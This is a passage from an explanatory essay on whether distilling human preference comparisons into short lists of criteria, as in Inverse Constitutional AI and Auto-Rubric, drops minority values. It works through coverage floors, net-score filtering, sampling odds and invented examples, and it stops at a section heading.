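# Does distilling preferences into a few universal criteria erase minority values?

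## What does it mean to distil preferences into criteria, and what could be lost?

Distilling preferences into criteria means condensing many human judgments about AI answers into a short list of written standards, such as "prefer the more truthful answer". A machine can then apply the list to answers that no person has judged. The judgments come from raters, who compare the outputs of a language model, the kind of system behind a chatbot. Developers use these judgments to train models and to rank them against each other. There may be tens of thousands of comparisons or far more, while the list may have only ten entries. People disagree about what makes a good answer, sometimes along religious, political or national lines, and a short list meant for everybody may leave out what only some of them want.

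### From a choice to a score

In a pairwise comparison, a rater sees a prompt and two answers and picks the better one. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who writes "I'm struggling with a loss." One answer offers comfort through the user's faith. The other is a secular reply about how healing takes time. Users differ in which answer they want.

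The dataset stores the prompt, the two answers and the rater's choice, but not the reason for it. In *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction*, Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026) trace the difficulty of distilling preferences into criteria to this missing reason. A rater who picked the religious answer may have wanted religious comfort, or may have found that answer warmer or better written, so any criterion later extracted from the choice is a guess.

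The usual way to learn from such data skips the reasons altogether. Developers train a reward model, a neural network that gives each answer a single score, and they tie the scores to the choices with a formula named after the statisticians Bradley and Terry:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two answers to the same prompt, and σ turns the gap between them into a probability. If the scores are equal, the model predicts an even split. If A scores one point higher, the model predicts that A wins about 73% of the time, and if A scores two points higher, about 88%. Training adjusts the network to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) note in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* that only the gaps matter, because adding the same constant to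 every score changes no prediction. A further round of training then pushes the chatbot towards answers that score well, with a penalty for drifting too far from its earlier behaviour. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback.

The formula uses the same r for every rater. If 70 of 100 raters prefer the secular answer to the grieving user, the best-fitting gap in r between the two answers is ln(70/30), or about 0.85. The gap would be the same if all 100 raters had identical tastes and each chose the secular answer seven times in ten. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) describes the underlying assumption that raters are interchangeable and that conflict between them is noise around a common truth.

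Later training can make the gap matter much more. In Halpern and colleagues' idealised formula, training multiplies the probability of each answer by e^(βr), where β sets how strongly training favours answers with a higher r, and then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. If a chatbot starts out giving both answers equally often, it ends up giving the religious answer 30% of the time at β = 1, which happens to match the raters, but 1.4% of the time at β = 5.

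### From principles to choices, and back again

Written criteria were first used in this process to produce preferences rather than to summarise them. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) at the AI company Anthropic wrote roughly ten principles in plain language and used them in two stages. In the first, a chatbot answered provocative prompts, criticised its answers against principles drawn at random, and revised the answers. The researchers then trained the chatbot on the revised answers. In the second, a language model compared pairs of answers according to a principle, and its verdicts replaced human verdicts on harmfulness, though people still judged helpfulness. A reward model learned from the comparisons, and the chatbot learned from the reward model, much as before. A language model that compares or scores answers in this way is now called an LLM judge.

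Bai and colleagues chose those ten principles in what they called a "fairly ad hoc" way, rather than distilling them from anyone's preferences. They thought that a larger set of stakeholders should redo the work and adapt the principles to where they would be used. In *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI*, Kundu, Bai and colleagues (2023) tried a single principle, roughly "do what's best for humanity", and concluded that general and specific principles both have value. In January 2026 Anthropic replaced its list of standalone principles with a long document that explains the reasons behind them, though its model Claude still uses the document to rank possible responses for training.

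In *Inverse Constitutional AI*, Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024) reverse the method, starting from the choices and looking for the principles. They seek the list of at most n principles under which an LLM judge reproduces the largest share of the original human choices, a share known as reconstruction accuracy. Roughly, they have a language model propose reasons for individual choices, then merge and test the proposals. They call the result a "lossy" compression and stress that it is not unique, since several lists may fit the same data equally well. A good fit also does not prove that the raters had those reasons in mind.

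The target itself favours criteria that affect many comparisons, because each comparison counts once, however much the outcome mattered to the person who made it. A criterion that a few people care about intensely, and that bears on only a few prompts, can add very little to the total.

Researchers call lists of criteria "constitutions" or "rubrics". *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) reserves "constitution" for a list that applies to every prompt and defines a "rubric", in its narrower sense, as a list for one particular prompt. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) uses "rubric" more broadly, for any structured set of explicit criteria that a judge can check one by one. In *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), a language model writes such criteria from a question and a reference answer. Each criterion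 has a title, a description and a weight, and is classed as essential, important, optional or a common pitfall.

For the grieving user, a constitution might contain "prefer the more compassionate answer". A rubric for that one prompt could include whether the answer acknowledges the loss and leaves room for faith. Prompt-specific rubrics solve the problem of rare topics because they can include criteria too specific for a list that covers all prompts. They don't solve the problem of divided opinion, because each rubric still produces one verdict for everyone who types the same prompt.

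### Who counts as a minority

The complaint that a list of criteria erases minority values can mean several things, because a "minority" can be people who are scarce in the data, people who belong to a distinct group in society, or people who are merely outvoted.

A group can be rare in preference data without being rare in the world. If a developer recruits mostly English speakers in the United States, Hindi speakers will be a tiny share of the raters, however many there are in India. Recruiting more widely would address this, and Zhang and colleagues show that it is feasible. For their survey, the polling firm YouGov recruited 15,000 people in samples representative of the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. But a small community will still make up only a small share of even a perfectly representative sample.

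Members of a cultural or demographic group, by contrast, may share a history and a language without sharing an opinion. Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Consensus*, warn against treating "Malaysian users" as one source of preferences. They cite a 2024 survey of Malaysian youth that found 49% in favour of keeping privileges for the Bumiputera (broadly, Malays and indigenous peoples) and 48% in favour of equal treatment. Among young Malays, 73% supported the privileges, while 65% of East Malaysians supported equal treatment. A separate list of criteria for each group would serve the average member better, but it would make the dissenters in each group a new minority.

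Other people lose on a single question. They may belong to no recognisable group and may win on the next question. Chua and colleagues asked 20 Malaysians to mark each of three answers to a prompt as acceptable or not, with three people judging each of the 107 prompts. On 79% of the prompts, at least two answers each had the approval of two or more judges, so picking one winner discarded another answer that a majority accepted. Their opening example is the date of Malaysia's independence, which could be 1957, when the Federation of Malaya became independent, or 1963, when Malaya joined with Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore to form Malaysia.

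The 79% is close to what chance would produce. Participants approved 65% of all the answers they saw, and random approvals at that rate would have given the same result for about 80% of prompts. The study does establish that people can find an answer acceptable without ranking it first, which a forced choice between two answers cannot show. It provides much less evidence about how deep the cultural disagreement is.

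The senses of "minority" overlap when the same people are repeatedly outvoted. *The Consensus Trap* (2026), a review of how developers label data, argues that majority voting silences minority perspectives by treating disagreement as noise, above all on subjective matters such as whether a remark is toxic. For preference data, the most useful definition of a minority is the broadest one: any raters who judge a matter differently from most raters, whether or not they form a group. How much the loss of their views should trouble anyone depends partly on whether they do form a group and whether they are repeatedly outvoted.

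### Four ways to lose a criterion

Suppose some raters think an answer to a grieving believer should draw on their faith. That criterion can fail those raters at four points.

A minority value may never reach the list of criteria because too few comparisons depend on it, or because raters were never offered an answer that reflects it. Zhang and colleagues sampled sets of four answers from each of 21 language models and found that, on average, only 15% of the sets contained an answer that leaned towards traditional values. When all four answers are secular, a devout rater has no way to record a preference for a traditional one.

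A minority value may reach the list and still be outweighed. "Respect the user's faith" could appear beside "stay neutral on religion", and a flat list has no rule for settling the conflict, so whoever or whatever applies the list has to supply one. Clifford and colleagues applied the same lists in two ways, with an LLM judge that read the whole list and with a simple vote in which each applicable criterion counted once. The two procedures reached the same verdict only 73% of the time, where coin-tossing would give 50%, so a good part of the decision depends on how the list is applied.

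A minority value may also be lost when its criterion is kept but the judge interprets the wording as the majority would. "Be supportive" might include religious comfort for the rater who inspired it, but an LLM judge might take it to mean calm, secular reassurance. Clifford and colleagues found that different language models often choose different answers when applying the same criterion, so the wording leaves room for interpretation. They did not test whether these interpretations tend to match the majority's, so this kind of loss is plausible but not yet shown.

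Finally, the criterion may be on the list, carry weight and be interpreted fairly, but still have no effect on what the chatbot writes, because training is imprecise. Anthropic warns that Claude's outputs might not always live up to its constitution.

A list of criteria that looks inclusive is weak evidence of inclusion, because reading it can reveal only one of these losses, a missing criterion. To detect an outweighed or misread criterion, someone has to go through the judge's verdicts on actual pairs, and only tests of the finished chatbot can show that a criterion had no effect.

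### What a short list competes with

People want short lists of criteria because they can read them. Bai and colleagues observed that nobody can feasibly summarise the joint effect of tens of thousands of preference labels, even when a developer publishes them all. They added that some set of principles governs any AI system, whether or not anyone has written it down. Critics can dispute principles that are written down. When Findeis and colleagues searched for undesirable patterns in two large datasets, they found that the rule "select the response that is overly lengthy and lacks brevity" agreed with about 57% of the human choices to which it applied. Hardly anyone would defend that as a goal. A developer who sees the rule in a list can delete it, whereas a reward model trained on the same data could learn the same bias without there being a written rule to remove.

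Reward models compress human preferences too, into neural weights that Xie, Huang and colleagues (2025) describe as opaque. In *From Implicit Weights to Explicit Rubrics*, they propose using written criteria instead, and derive about 60 of them, under five headings, from just 70 comparisons. A small language model judging by those criteria scored 80.9% on RewardBench2, a standard test of reward models, against 78.2% for a reward model trained on 26 million comparisons. They conclude that the signals needed for alignment are "highly compressible".

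That seems right for the matters such a test covers, but minority criteria may still be lost in distillation. If one rater in a hundred holds some view and each comparison comes from a different rater picked at random, there is about an even chance that none of 70 comparisons comes from someone who holds it. A high score on a shared answer key would not show that the view was missing.

A reward model has an advantage over a short list of criteria because it can capture more conditions. Its score depends on the prompt as well as the answer, so with enough data it could learn to score religious comfort highly when the user mentions prayer and poorly when the user does not. Ten general sentences can hold few such conditions. Findeis and colleagues concede that a reward model may be the better choice where accuracy is critical. But a reward model also has one score for everybody, so it cannot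 satisfy two users who type the same words and want opposite things. Halpern and colleagues argue that constitutions inherit the same problem of aggregation "one level up".

Any short list of criteria loses some of the variety in what people want, but so does everything else a developer could realistically use. It is therefore more useful to compare the short list with the realistic alternatives: a reward model, a longer or more conditional list, separate lists for separate groups or individuals, or an LLM judge with no list. The lack of a criterion about religious comfort, for example, counts against the short list to the extent that one of these alternatives would have given the grieving believer a better answer.

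## How are thousands of judgments turned into a short list?

Methods for distilling preferences generate possible reasons for individual choices, then select which to keep as criteria. A language model usually generates the reasons, and the methods differ more in which ones they keep. Inverse Constitutional AI keeps criteria that account for many choices, while Auto-Rubric, which Xie and colleagues developed at the Chinese company Alibaba, keeps criteria that differ from one another.

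### Inverse Constitutional AI

Findeis and colleagues write their goal as a formula:

maximise over c: agreement(p_o, p_M(c)), subject to |c| ≤ n

Here c is a list of criteria and |c| is the number of criteria on it. p_o is the set of original human choices, and p_M(c) is the set of choices a language model M makes when it judges the same pairs by the list. Reconstruction accuracy is the agreement between these two sets of choices. Nobody can search through every possible list of English sentences, so Findeis and colleagues approximate the solution in five steps.

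First, a language model receives one comparison at a time, along with the rater's choice, and proposes criteria that would explain the choice. By default, it does this twice, with differently worded instructions, and proposes several criteria each time. If the rater chose the religious answer for the grieving user, the proposals might include "select the response that draws on the user's faith" and "select the warmer response".

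Many of the proposals will be nearly identical, so the second step groups them. An embedding model converts each sentence into a vector, a long list of numbers, so that sentences with similar meanings get similar vectors. The k-means algorithm then sorts the vectors into k clusters. The third step draws one criterion at random from each cluster and discards the rest. If k is too small, a good criterion may be discarded before it is tested. *Decoding Human Preferences in Alignment* (2025) criticises this stage because a criterion tailored to one comparison can end up representing a whole cluster. It instead takes the criterion nearest the cluster's centre.

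In the fourth step, a language model applies each remaining criterion to every comparison and records a vote for the first answer, a vote for the second, or "not relevant". Comparing these votes with the raters' choices gives the number of correct, incorrect and not relevant votes for each criterion. The fifth step uses these counts to remove criteria that do not improve the reconstruction and, by default, those relevant to less than 10% of the comparisons. It then ranks the rest by correct votes minus incorrect votes and keeps the top n.

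Testing and filtering matter most. Findeis and colleagues made a toy dataset of 30 comparisons from three arbitrary rules: prefer cats to dogs, green to blue, and lemon to raspberry ice cream. With the distilled lists, GPT-3.5-Turbo, an older OpenAI model, reproduced 87% of the choices. When the researchers skipped testing and filtering and picked criteria at random, it reproduced only 52%, about chance.

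Findeis and colleagues also used this toy dataset to choose the length of the list. Accuracy rose until n = 5 and then levelled off, so they settled on five criteria but warned that other datasets might need a different number. Real datasets probably do. Clifford and colleagues found that, in three collections of human choices, the gains became marginal only after 20 to 30 criteria. In one of the three, accuracy then fell because weaker criteria began to outvote better ones.

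A short list can capture unusual preferences if they are consistent across the data. Findeis and colleagues tested their method on AlpacaEval, which contains 648 human comparisons of answers to general instructions. An AI judge did about as well with a list as without one, since its default choices already matched the raters'. The researchers then reversed every choice, as if the raters had preferred the answers they rejected. Without a list, OpenAI's GPT-4o agreed with 27% of the reversed choices. With a list distilled from 65 comparisons, it agreed with 66%. When raters want different things, however, the filter has to favor some preferences over others.

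### What passes the filter

Correct votes minus incorrect votes combines two properties of a criterion. One is coverage, the share of comparisons to which it applies. The other is accuracy, the share of those comparisons on which it agrees with the rater. Per 1,000 comparisons:

net score = 1,000 × coverage × (2 × accuracy − 1)

A criterion that applies to every comparison and is right 55% of the time scores 100. One that applies to a tenth of the comparisons and is right 95% of the time scores 90, so it ranks lower.

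Findeis and colleagues measured the coverage and accuracy of several questionable criteria on three datasets: AlpacaEval, Chatbot Arena and PRISM. Chatbot Arena collects choices from members of the public on prompts they wrote themselves. For PRISM, about 1,400 people from diverse backgrounds talked to chatbots, often about values and controversial topics. The table gives the net scores calculated from these measurements, with coverage and accuracy in brackets.

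| "Select the response that..." | AlpacaEval | Chatbot Arena | PRISM |
|---|---|---|---|
| "is overly lengthy and lacks brevity" | +35 (80%, 52%) | +138 (97%, 57%) | +149 (97%, 58%) |
| "provides a numbered list format" | +57 (12%, 73%) | +112 (46%, 62%) | +76 (18%, 72%) |
| "emphasizes neutrality over providing information" | 0 (2%, 50%) | −19 (10%, 41%) | +74 (46%, 58%) |

On Chatbot Arena and PRISM, the rule favouring overlong answers ranks above the rule favouring numbered lists. The length rule is much less accurate on any single choice, but it applies to nearly all of them.

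The neutrality rule would pass the filter in PRISM but fail in the other two datasets. It would fail in Chatbot Arena because raters mostly chose against it, and in AlpacaEval because it hardly ever applies. Its accuracy in AlpacaEval is based on about 14 comparisons. The list therefore depends on what the raters talked about as well as what they wanted.

The 10% floor is meant to keep out criteria that fit one comparison and little else. Language models propose many of these, and they can fill up a list that has no floor. One list that Clifford and colleagues distilled from AlpacaEval without such a floor included "select the response that includes more specific hashtags". But 10% is high for real data. Clifford and colleagues ran the method on three datasets with six language models and selected 30 criteria each time. In 16 of the 18 combinations, the median criterion applied to less than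 10% of the training comparisons, so the default floor would have removed at least half the list.

Clifford and colleagues also tried a gentler procedure called ICAI+. It sets the floor at 2% to 4% and revises middling criteria instead of just keeping or deleting them. If a criterion is right on, say, 60% of the comparisons it covers, a language model receives examples of the criterion's successes and failures and rewrites it. The results often contain exceptions, such as "except when the prompt requests brevity or a simplified format". A short list can therefore hold a few exceptions, although each makes its criterion longer and harder to apply. The revisions improved reconstruction only slightly, with an LLM judge reproducing 65.5% of new choices using the revised criteria and 64.5% using the originals.

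Another weakness of ranking by net score is repetition, because close variants of a high-scoring criterion such as "give concrete examples" also score well. In one ranking of ICAI+ criteria by net score, five of the top ten were about giving specific examples or details. Clifford and colleagues got more varied lists by adding criteria one at a time, always choosing the one that most improved a majority vote among the criteria already selected. Yet the varied lists predicted new choices no better than the repetitive ones, so reconstruction accuracy, the standard measure of a list's quality, is evidently a poor guide to its variety.

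### Auto-Rubric

Auto-Rubric aims directly for variety. It too starts from single comparisons, but checks each proposal immediately. A language model writes criteria to explain a rater's choice between two answers, then uses them to judge the same answers. If its choice differs from the rater's, it receives feedback and revises the criteria, up to ten times. On HelpSteer3, a dataset with human judgments, the first attempts matched the rater's choice 86% of the time, and revision raised this to 96%. On UltraFeedback, where the AI model GPT-4 supplied the judgments, the figures were 94% and 99%. Xie and colleagues suspect that GPT-4 judges more uniformly than people do.

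Every criterion that passes this check fits at least one real choice. Auto-Rubric then selects criteria by their coding rate, which measures how much a set of sentences varies in meaning. Unlike Inverse Constitutional AI, it does not measure how many other choices each criterion fits.

Picture each criterion as an arrow whose direction stands for its meaning. Two criteria with the same meaning point the same way, while two unrelated criteria are at right angles. A set of arrows that all point the same way has a low coding rate, and a set that spreads out in many directions has a high one. The formula is:

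C = ½ log det(I + EᵀE / (ε²|R|))

The columns of E are the arrows, which come from an embedding model, and EᵀE is a table of how similar each pair of criteria is. I is the identity matrix, and |R| is the number of criteria in the set. The determinant, det, grows as the arrows spread apart. The tolerance ε controls how finely the measure distinguishes between meanings, and Xie and colleagues set it to 0.5.

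For example, if each criterion is represented by an arrow of length one and the logarithms are natural, a single criterion has a coding rate of 0.80. Adding a second criterion with the same meaning leaves the rate at 0.80, while a closely related one (similarity 0.8) raises it to 0.93 and an unrelated one raises it to 1.10. The algorithm repeatedly adds whichever candidate raises the rate most.

Xie and colleagues fed the algorithm ten comparisons at a time. The gain turned negative at the sixth batch, and the algorithm stopped after the seventh, with about 60 criteria from 70 comparisons. A language model then merged these criteria under five headings, called dimensions. For HelpSteer3, the dimensions are factual accuracy, compliance with the user's requirements, clarity, comprehensive coverage, and fidelity to narrative and context. Each has four concrete checks, for a total of 20.

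This way of selecting could help an unusual criterion. Coding rate depends on how distinct a criterion is, not how popular it is, so a reason behind one choice in the sample can be selected over a reason behind fifty if it adds a new meaning. "Draw on the user's faith" would not have to apply to 10% of the comparisons, but it would have to appear among the first 70 and then survive the merger. In that step, a language model organizes the criteria using its own judgment rather than popularity or distinctness, and it is instructed to produce headings that do not contradict one another. None of the 20 final checks mentions religion, politics or culture.

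A general criterion can still cover a culturally specific case. In an example from Xie and colleagues, a user asked for an Indonesian recipe, and the judge used the heading on narrative and context to check whether an answer kept authentic details, such as sweet soy sauce instead of ordinary soy sauce. This is encouraging, but it is a single example chosen by the researchers, and the user had asked for an Indonesian dish. It doesn't show what the judge would do when raters disagree about values.

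### How compressible are preferences?

Xie and colleagues infer from the early stop that human preferences follow "a compact set of latent rubrics". They used about 1.5% of the available data and believe that the rest mostly repeats the same principles. Their results seem to support this, since they scored 80.9% on RewardBench2, against 78.2% for the reward model trained on 26 million comparisons.

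But most of that score does not come from the list. The judge was Qwen3-8B, a small open model from Alibaba that also formed the basis of the reward model, and it already scored 74.4% without any list. The averages over four benchmarks make the point more clearly:

| Judge or reward model | Average score |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B without a list | 81.84% |
| Qwen3-8B with a list from Inverse Constitutional AI | 84.45% |
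| Qwen3-8B with the Auto-Rubric list | 84.60% |
| Reward model built on Qwen3-8B | 81.98% |
| Best trained reward model in the comparison | 90.93% |

Without any criteria, the judge, Qwen3-8B, already scored nearly as high as the reward model of its own size, and the list drawn from 70 comparisons added less than three points. Contrasting 70 comparisons with 26 million therefore ignores what Qwen3-8B had learned about good answers in its own training. The same list raised the score of a weaker judge, Llama-3.1-8B, only from 43.8% to 45.4% on RewardBench2. The best trained reward model is still more than six points ahead of Qwen3-8B with its list, so a list of this length has not captured everything that even these benchmarks measure.

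*Auto-Rubric as Reward* (2026), which extends the method to image generation, offers an explanation that fits these numbers better. It describes the list as a way of bringing out "internalized preference knowledge" that the judge already has. On this account, the judge lacked a structured way to apply that knowledge. A very short list can then be enough, as a short reminder can be for an expert, even if human preferences are not simple.

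Two further results show that the score hardly depends on whose judgments are used. When Xie and colleagues replaced the human judgments with GPT-4's, the average barely changed, from 84.60% to 84.42%. They also ran the method five times on different samples of human comparisons. Each run produced a different list, but the scores on RewardBench2 varied by only about 0.4 points (one standard deviation). Xie and colleagues present this as robustness, which it is for a general-purpose judge, but it also makes the score a poor way to detect what particular raters wanted.

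The early stop is weaker evidence than it looks, because the formula would produce a flattening curve even if human values were endlessly varied. With arrows of length one and ε = 0.5, the coding rate can never exceed 2, however many criteria there are. If every new criterion were completely unrelated to the earlier ones, ten would reach a rate of 1.68 and sixty would reach 1.94. Xie and colleagues did see the gain turn negative, which cannot happen with unrelated criteria, so their later batches must have contained some real overlap. But one language model wrote all of those criteria, based on 70 everyday comparisons that may have offered few occasions for deeper differences to show.

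A more basic problem is that the benchmarks score every judge against the same answer key. This makes sense for factual accuracy and mathematics, two of the categories in RewardBench2, but it means a list that ignored a devout user's criterion could still get full marks. Findeis and colleagues had already warned that preferences close to a judge's own are hard to test, because the list can do little to change the judge's decisions.

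Human choices look much harder to compress when there is no cleaned-up answer key. With 30 criteria, Clifford and colleagues reconstructed about 65% of the choices in AlpacaEval, Chatbot Arena and PRISM, where random guessing would get 50%. When Xie and colleagues tested their five headings separately on held-out comparisons, the headings applied to 72–98% of the comparisons and agreed with the recorded choice 59–68% of the time. Some of the shortfall must be noise, because raters get tired or click carelessly. Some may come from criteria missing from the lists, and some from disagreement between raters, which no single list could reproduce. Pooled accuracy figures cannot separate these causes.

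The list can still be useful. Xie and colleagues had their judge label pairs of answers and trained a small chatbot on the labels. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult prompts, it won 57.0% of comparisons after a correction for style, while a chatbot trained with a leading reward model won 50.3%. Before the correction, the reward model's chatbot was slightly ahead, and Xie and colleagues conclude that it had learned to write at length. So 70 comparisons can be enough to steer a capable model towards a widely shared idea of a good answer, but they are far too few to establish that people share all their criteria.

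### Other ways to make a list

Any harm from the filters comes when a method looks for criteria that hold across a whole dataset. *OpenRubrics* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) instead generates separate criteria for each prompt. A language model compares the preferred and rejected answers to a prompt and identifies what separates them. It sorts these criteria into hard rules, which are explicit demands in the prompt such as a word limit, and principles, which are broader qualities such as sound reasoning. The same model then judges the two answers by these criteria, and the researchers drop the example if its verdict contradicts the recorded choice. Their finished system, which both writes criteria and judges by them, beat other judges of its size by 8.4% on average.

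Liu and colleagues don't require a criterion to apply to a minimum share of prompts, so the criteria can include one about prayer when the prompt mentions prayer. For new prompts, a second model, trained on the examples that passed the check, writes the criteria. It receives only the prompt, so a believer and an atheist who type the same words get the same criteria. For the medical and scientific prompts, existing reward models ranked the answers instead of people, so the criteria for those prompts summarise the models' rankings.

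Prompt-specific criteria can also be redundant. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CDRRM*, found that most examples in existing datasets of this kind carried at least seven criteria. When they deleted a few at random from the training data and retrained the judge, accuracy changed by no more than 0.42 points from a baseline of 95.65%. They took this as proof of redundancy and built a method that writes fewer criteria. Their interpretation is plausible for the average criterion. But random deletion removes different criteria from different examples, so a value that appears in many examples survives in most of them. The experiment doesn't show what would happen if one kind of criterion were removed from every example. If few test items depended on it, average accuracy would barely change.

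Kingslin, Natekar and colleagues (2026), in *Democratic ICAI*, change how the first step generates reasons. They argue that Inverse Constitutional AI misses much of the reasoning behind each choice because it explains the choice in a single pass. In their method, several personas debate each comparison and offer competing reasons, and the criteria are drawn from this larger pool. On two benchmarks of creative work, it predicted preferences better on average than the earlier approach, and LLM judges preferred its lists.

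A wider pool gives an uncommon reason a better chance of being written down. One persona might argue that the religious answer comforted the user through faith while another credits its warmth, and both reasons would go forward. But the debate is only loosely democratic, because the raters take no part in it. Whether it includes a devout rater's actual reason depends on which personas the method brings in and how well a language model plays them.

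## At which steps can a minority's criterion drop out?

A minority's criterion can drop out at four points before the list is final. The sample may lack the comparisons that depend on it, merging may discard its wording, the filter may remove it because it applies too rarely, or the majority may outvote it. An invented example shows how large each loss can be.

In an invented dataset, 100 raters make 10 comparisons each. Twelve of the raters are devout, so they supply 120 of the 1,000 comparisons. The criterion "draw on the user's faith" applies to 30 comparisons, all made by devout raters. It matches the rater's choice in 27 of them.

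### Lost before the filter

Auto-Rubric needed only 70 comparisons to produce its list. If a developer draws 70 comparisons at random from a large pool in which 3% depend on faith, the chance of drawing none of that 3% is 0.97^70, or about 12%. For a view that matters in 1% of comparisons, the chance is about 49%. Getting the chance below 5% takes 99 comparisons at 3% and 299 at 1%.

These figures assume that the developer draws each comparison independently. If the developer instead picks 7 of the 100 raters and takes all ten comparisons from each, the sample still has 70 comparisons, but there is about a 40% chance that it includes no devout rater.

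Auto-Rubric's stopping rule offers little protection for a minority's criterion. Xie and colleagues stop after two batches of ten comparisons in a row bring no gain in variety. If 3% of the comparisons in the pool were about faith, two batches in a row would still contain none of them 54% of the time. Xie and colleagues warn that criteria distilled from general chat may miss the nuances of specialised domains, but their example is adversarial safety, not culture.

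A proposed criterion can still be lost when the method merges similar proposals. Inverse Constitutional AI groups proposals into clusters and keeps one wording at random from each, so when Clifford and colleagues sorted 400 proposals into 100 clusters, the method discarded 300. Suppose a cluster about comforting replies holds nine proposals about warmth and one about faith. The proposal about faith has a one in ten chance of being kept. If "select the warmer response" is kept instead, it will favour a religious answer only when that answer is also the warmer one.

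*Decoding Human Preferences in Alignment* recommends taking the wording nearest the cluster's centre. That would probably make the problem worse here, because the centre of this cluster is about warmth. The change is well motivated, since one proposal in the original method was "Select the response that engages with the user's interest in Sahawiq", a Yemeni hot sauce, and few people would want that on a universal list. But distance from the centre can't distinguish a criterion that is accidentally specific from one that expresses a value few people hold.

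In a second version in *Decoding Human Preferences in Alignment*, a language model proposes criteria that explain three similar comparisons at once. The selection method is meant to produce triplets in which most of the comparisons share a rule, so a reason behind one isolated choice is unlikely to be proposed. This version raised reconstruction accuracy from 71.2% to 76.2% on comparisons with large differences in AI-assigned ratings, but made almost no difference on ordinary human judgments of harmlessness (60.65% against 60.75%).

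Auto-Rubric leaves its final merger to a language model, and evidence from a related task suggests that language models condense opinions unevenly. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) tested 18 language models on summarising opinions that 3,000 people in the United States had written on ten social and policy questions. The summaries systematically under-represented minority positions. A model trained on the judgments of 3,600 other people scored the summaries. Its scores correlated only moderately (about 0.48) with the judgments of a further 900 people, so small differences between summaries mean little. Still, the participants had put their opinions into words, which gives a language model more information than a choice between two answers.

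### Too rare to keep

Suppose the faith criterion does reach the filter. It is right 90% of the time, but it covers only 3% of the comparisons, so Inverse Constitutional AI's default minimum coverage of 10% removes it. If the judge then has to guess on those 30 comparisons, it gets 15 right instead of 27. Losing those 12 correct verdicts lowers agreement by 1.2 percentage points overall and by 10 points for the devout raters.

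Even without the floor, the faith criterion might not make the list. Its net score is 27 − 3 = 24, and a criterion that applies to all 1,000 comparisons gets the same score by being right 51.2% of the time. If the list has only five or ten places, several blander criteria would probably score higher and fill them.

The lower floors in ICAI+ would help only some of the time, because Clifford and colleagues estimated coverage from at most 100 comparisons. In a random sample of 100, a criterion with a true coverage of 3% fails the 2% floor (applies to fewer than two comparisons) about one time in five. It fails the 4% floor (applies to fewer than four) about two times in three.

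A coverage of 3% is realistic for contentious subjects. Among the questionable criteria that Findeis and colleagues tested on real data, three mention politics:

| "Select the response that..." | Coverage in AlpacaEval | Coverage in Chatbot Arena | Coverage in PRISM |
|---|---|---|---|
| "lacks nuance in political analysis" | 1.7% | 2.7% | 11.1% |
| "lacks neutrality in political matters" | 1.4% | 2.7% | 9.8% |
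| "promotes divisive political statements" | 0.9% | 1.8% | 6.6% |

Two of the three fall below 10% even in PRISM, where many conversations were about controversial topics. PRISM raters mostly chose against divisive statements, so "avoid divisive political statements" would be a fairly accurate criterion there, at about 61%, but the default floor would still remove it.

Findeis and colleagues found no direct evidence of social or cultural biases in their lists. They think this is partly because the lists favour broadly applicable criteria, while such biases often affect small subsets of the data. They mean prejudices that a developer would want to find and remove, but a coverage floor hides a minority's values in the same way. They suggest generating more proposals per comparison and looking beyond the top of the ranking.

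### Outvoted

The filter can also drop a criterion that applies to many comparisons. Suppose that "give firm moral guidance" applies to 200 of the 1,000 invented comparisons, 24 of them made by the devout raters. The devout raters follow it every time, and the other raters follow it a quarter of the time. It matches the raters' choices in 24 + 44 = 68 comparisons and contradicts them in 132, so the filter drops it. The opposite criterion, "lay out the options without taking sides", matches their choices in 132 of the 200, so the filter keeps it. Its accuracy is 66% overall, 75% for the majority and 0% for the devout raters.

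Pooled accuracy cannot reveal this pattern. "Give firm moral guidance" is right 34% of the time, and it would score the same if every rater, devout or not, followed it in about a third of cases. Dropping it would then disappoint every rater occasionally, rather than the same 12 people every time, as in the invented example.

Recruiting more devout raters would help with sampling and with the coverage floor, but it would do little to fix the problem of being outvoted. "Give firm moral guidance" is right more often than wrong only once devout raters make more than a third of the comparisons to which it applies. Above that share, the list leaves out the other raters' preference instead.

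The table compares the two losses at the filter. The first row starts from a judge that has the faith criterion, and the second starts from a judge that guesses on all 200 comparisons about moral guidance.

| Change to the invented list | All raters | Majority | Devout raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop "draw on the user's faith" | −1.2 points | 0 | −10 points |
| Add "lay out the options without taking sides" | +3.2 points | +5 points | −10 points |

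The devout raters lose 10 points in both rows, but overall accuracy barely falls in the first and rises in the second. A developer who tracks only overall accuracy would probably overlook the first loss and would count the second as an improvement.

### Accuracy by group

Developers should therefore report reconstruction accuracy for each group of raters as well as overall. *Toward Collective-Centric Evaluation of Preference Inference for Participatory Democracy* (2026) proposes something similar for systems that predict how people would have voted on propositions they skipped. One of its measures is the lowest accuracy for any group. Another, meant to detect false consensus, is the largest distortion the predictions cause in any group's approval rate. The groups can be defined by demographics or by voting patterns, and the latter would suit minorities that share an opinion but no demographic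 label.

Figures for small groups are noisy, however. If a judge agrees with about 65% of the choices, the 95% margin of error is roughly 3 points for 1,000 comparisons and 9 points for the devout raters' 120. The true margin would be wider, because one person's ten comparisons are not independent. Testing two lists on the same comparisons gives a more precise estimate of the difference between them.

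PRISM records where raters were born, so it would allow this kind of breakdown. Clifford and colleagues used PRISM but report their results by dataset and language model, not by group of raters.

### Lists for two groups and two users

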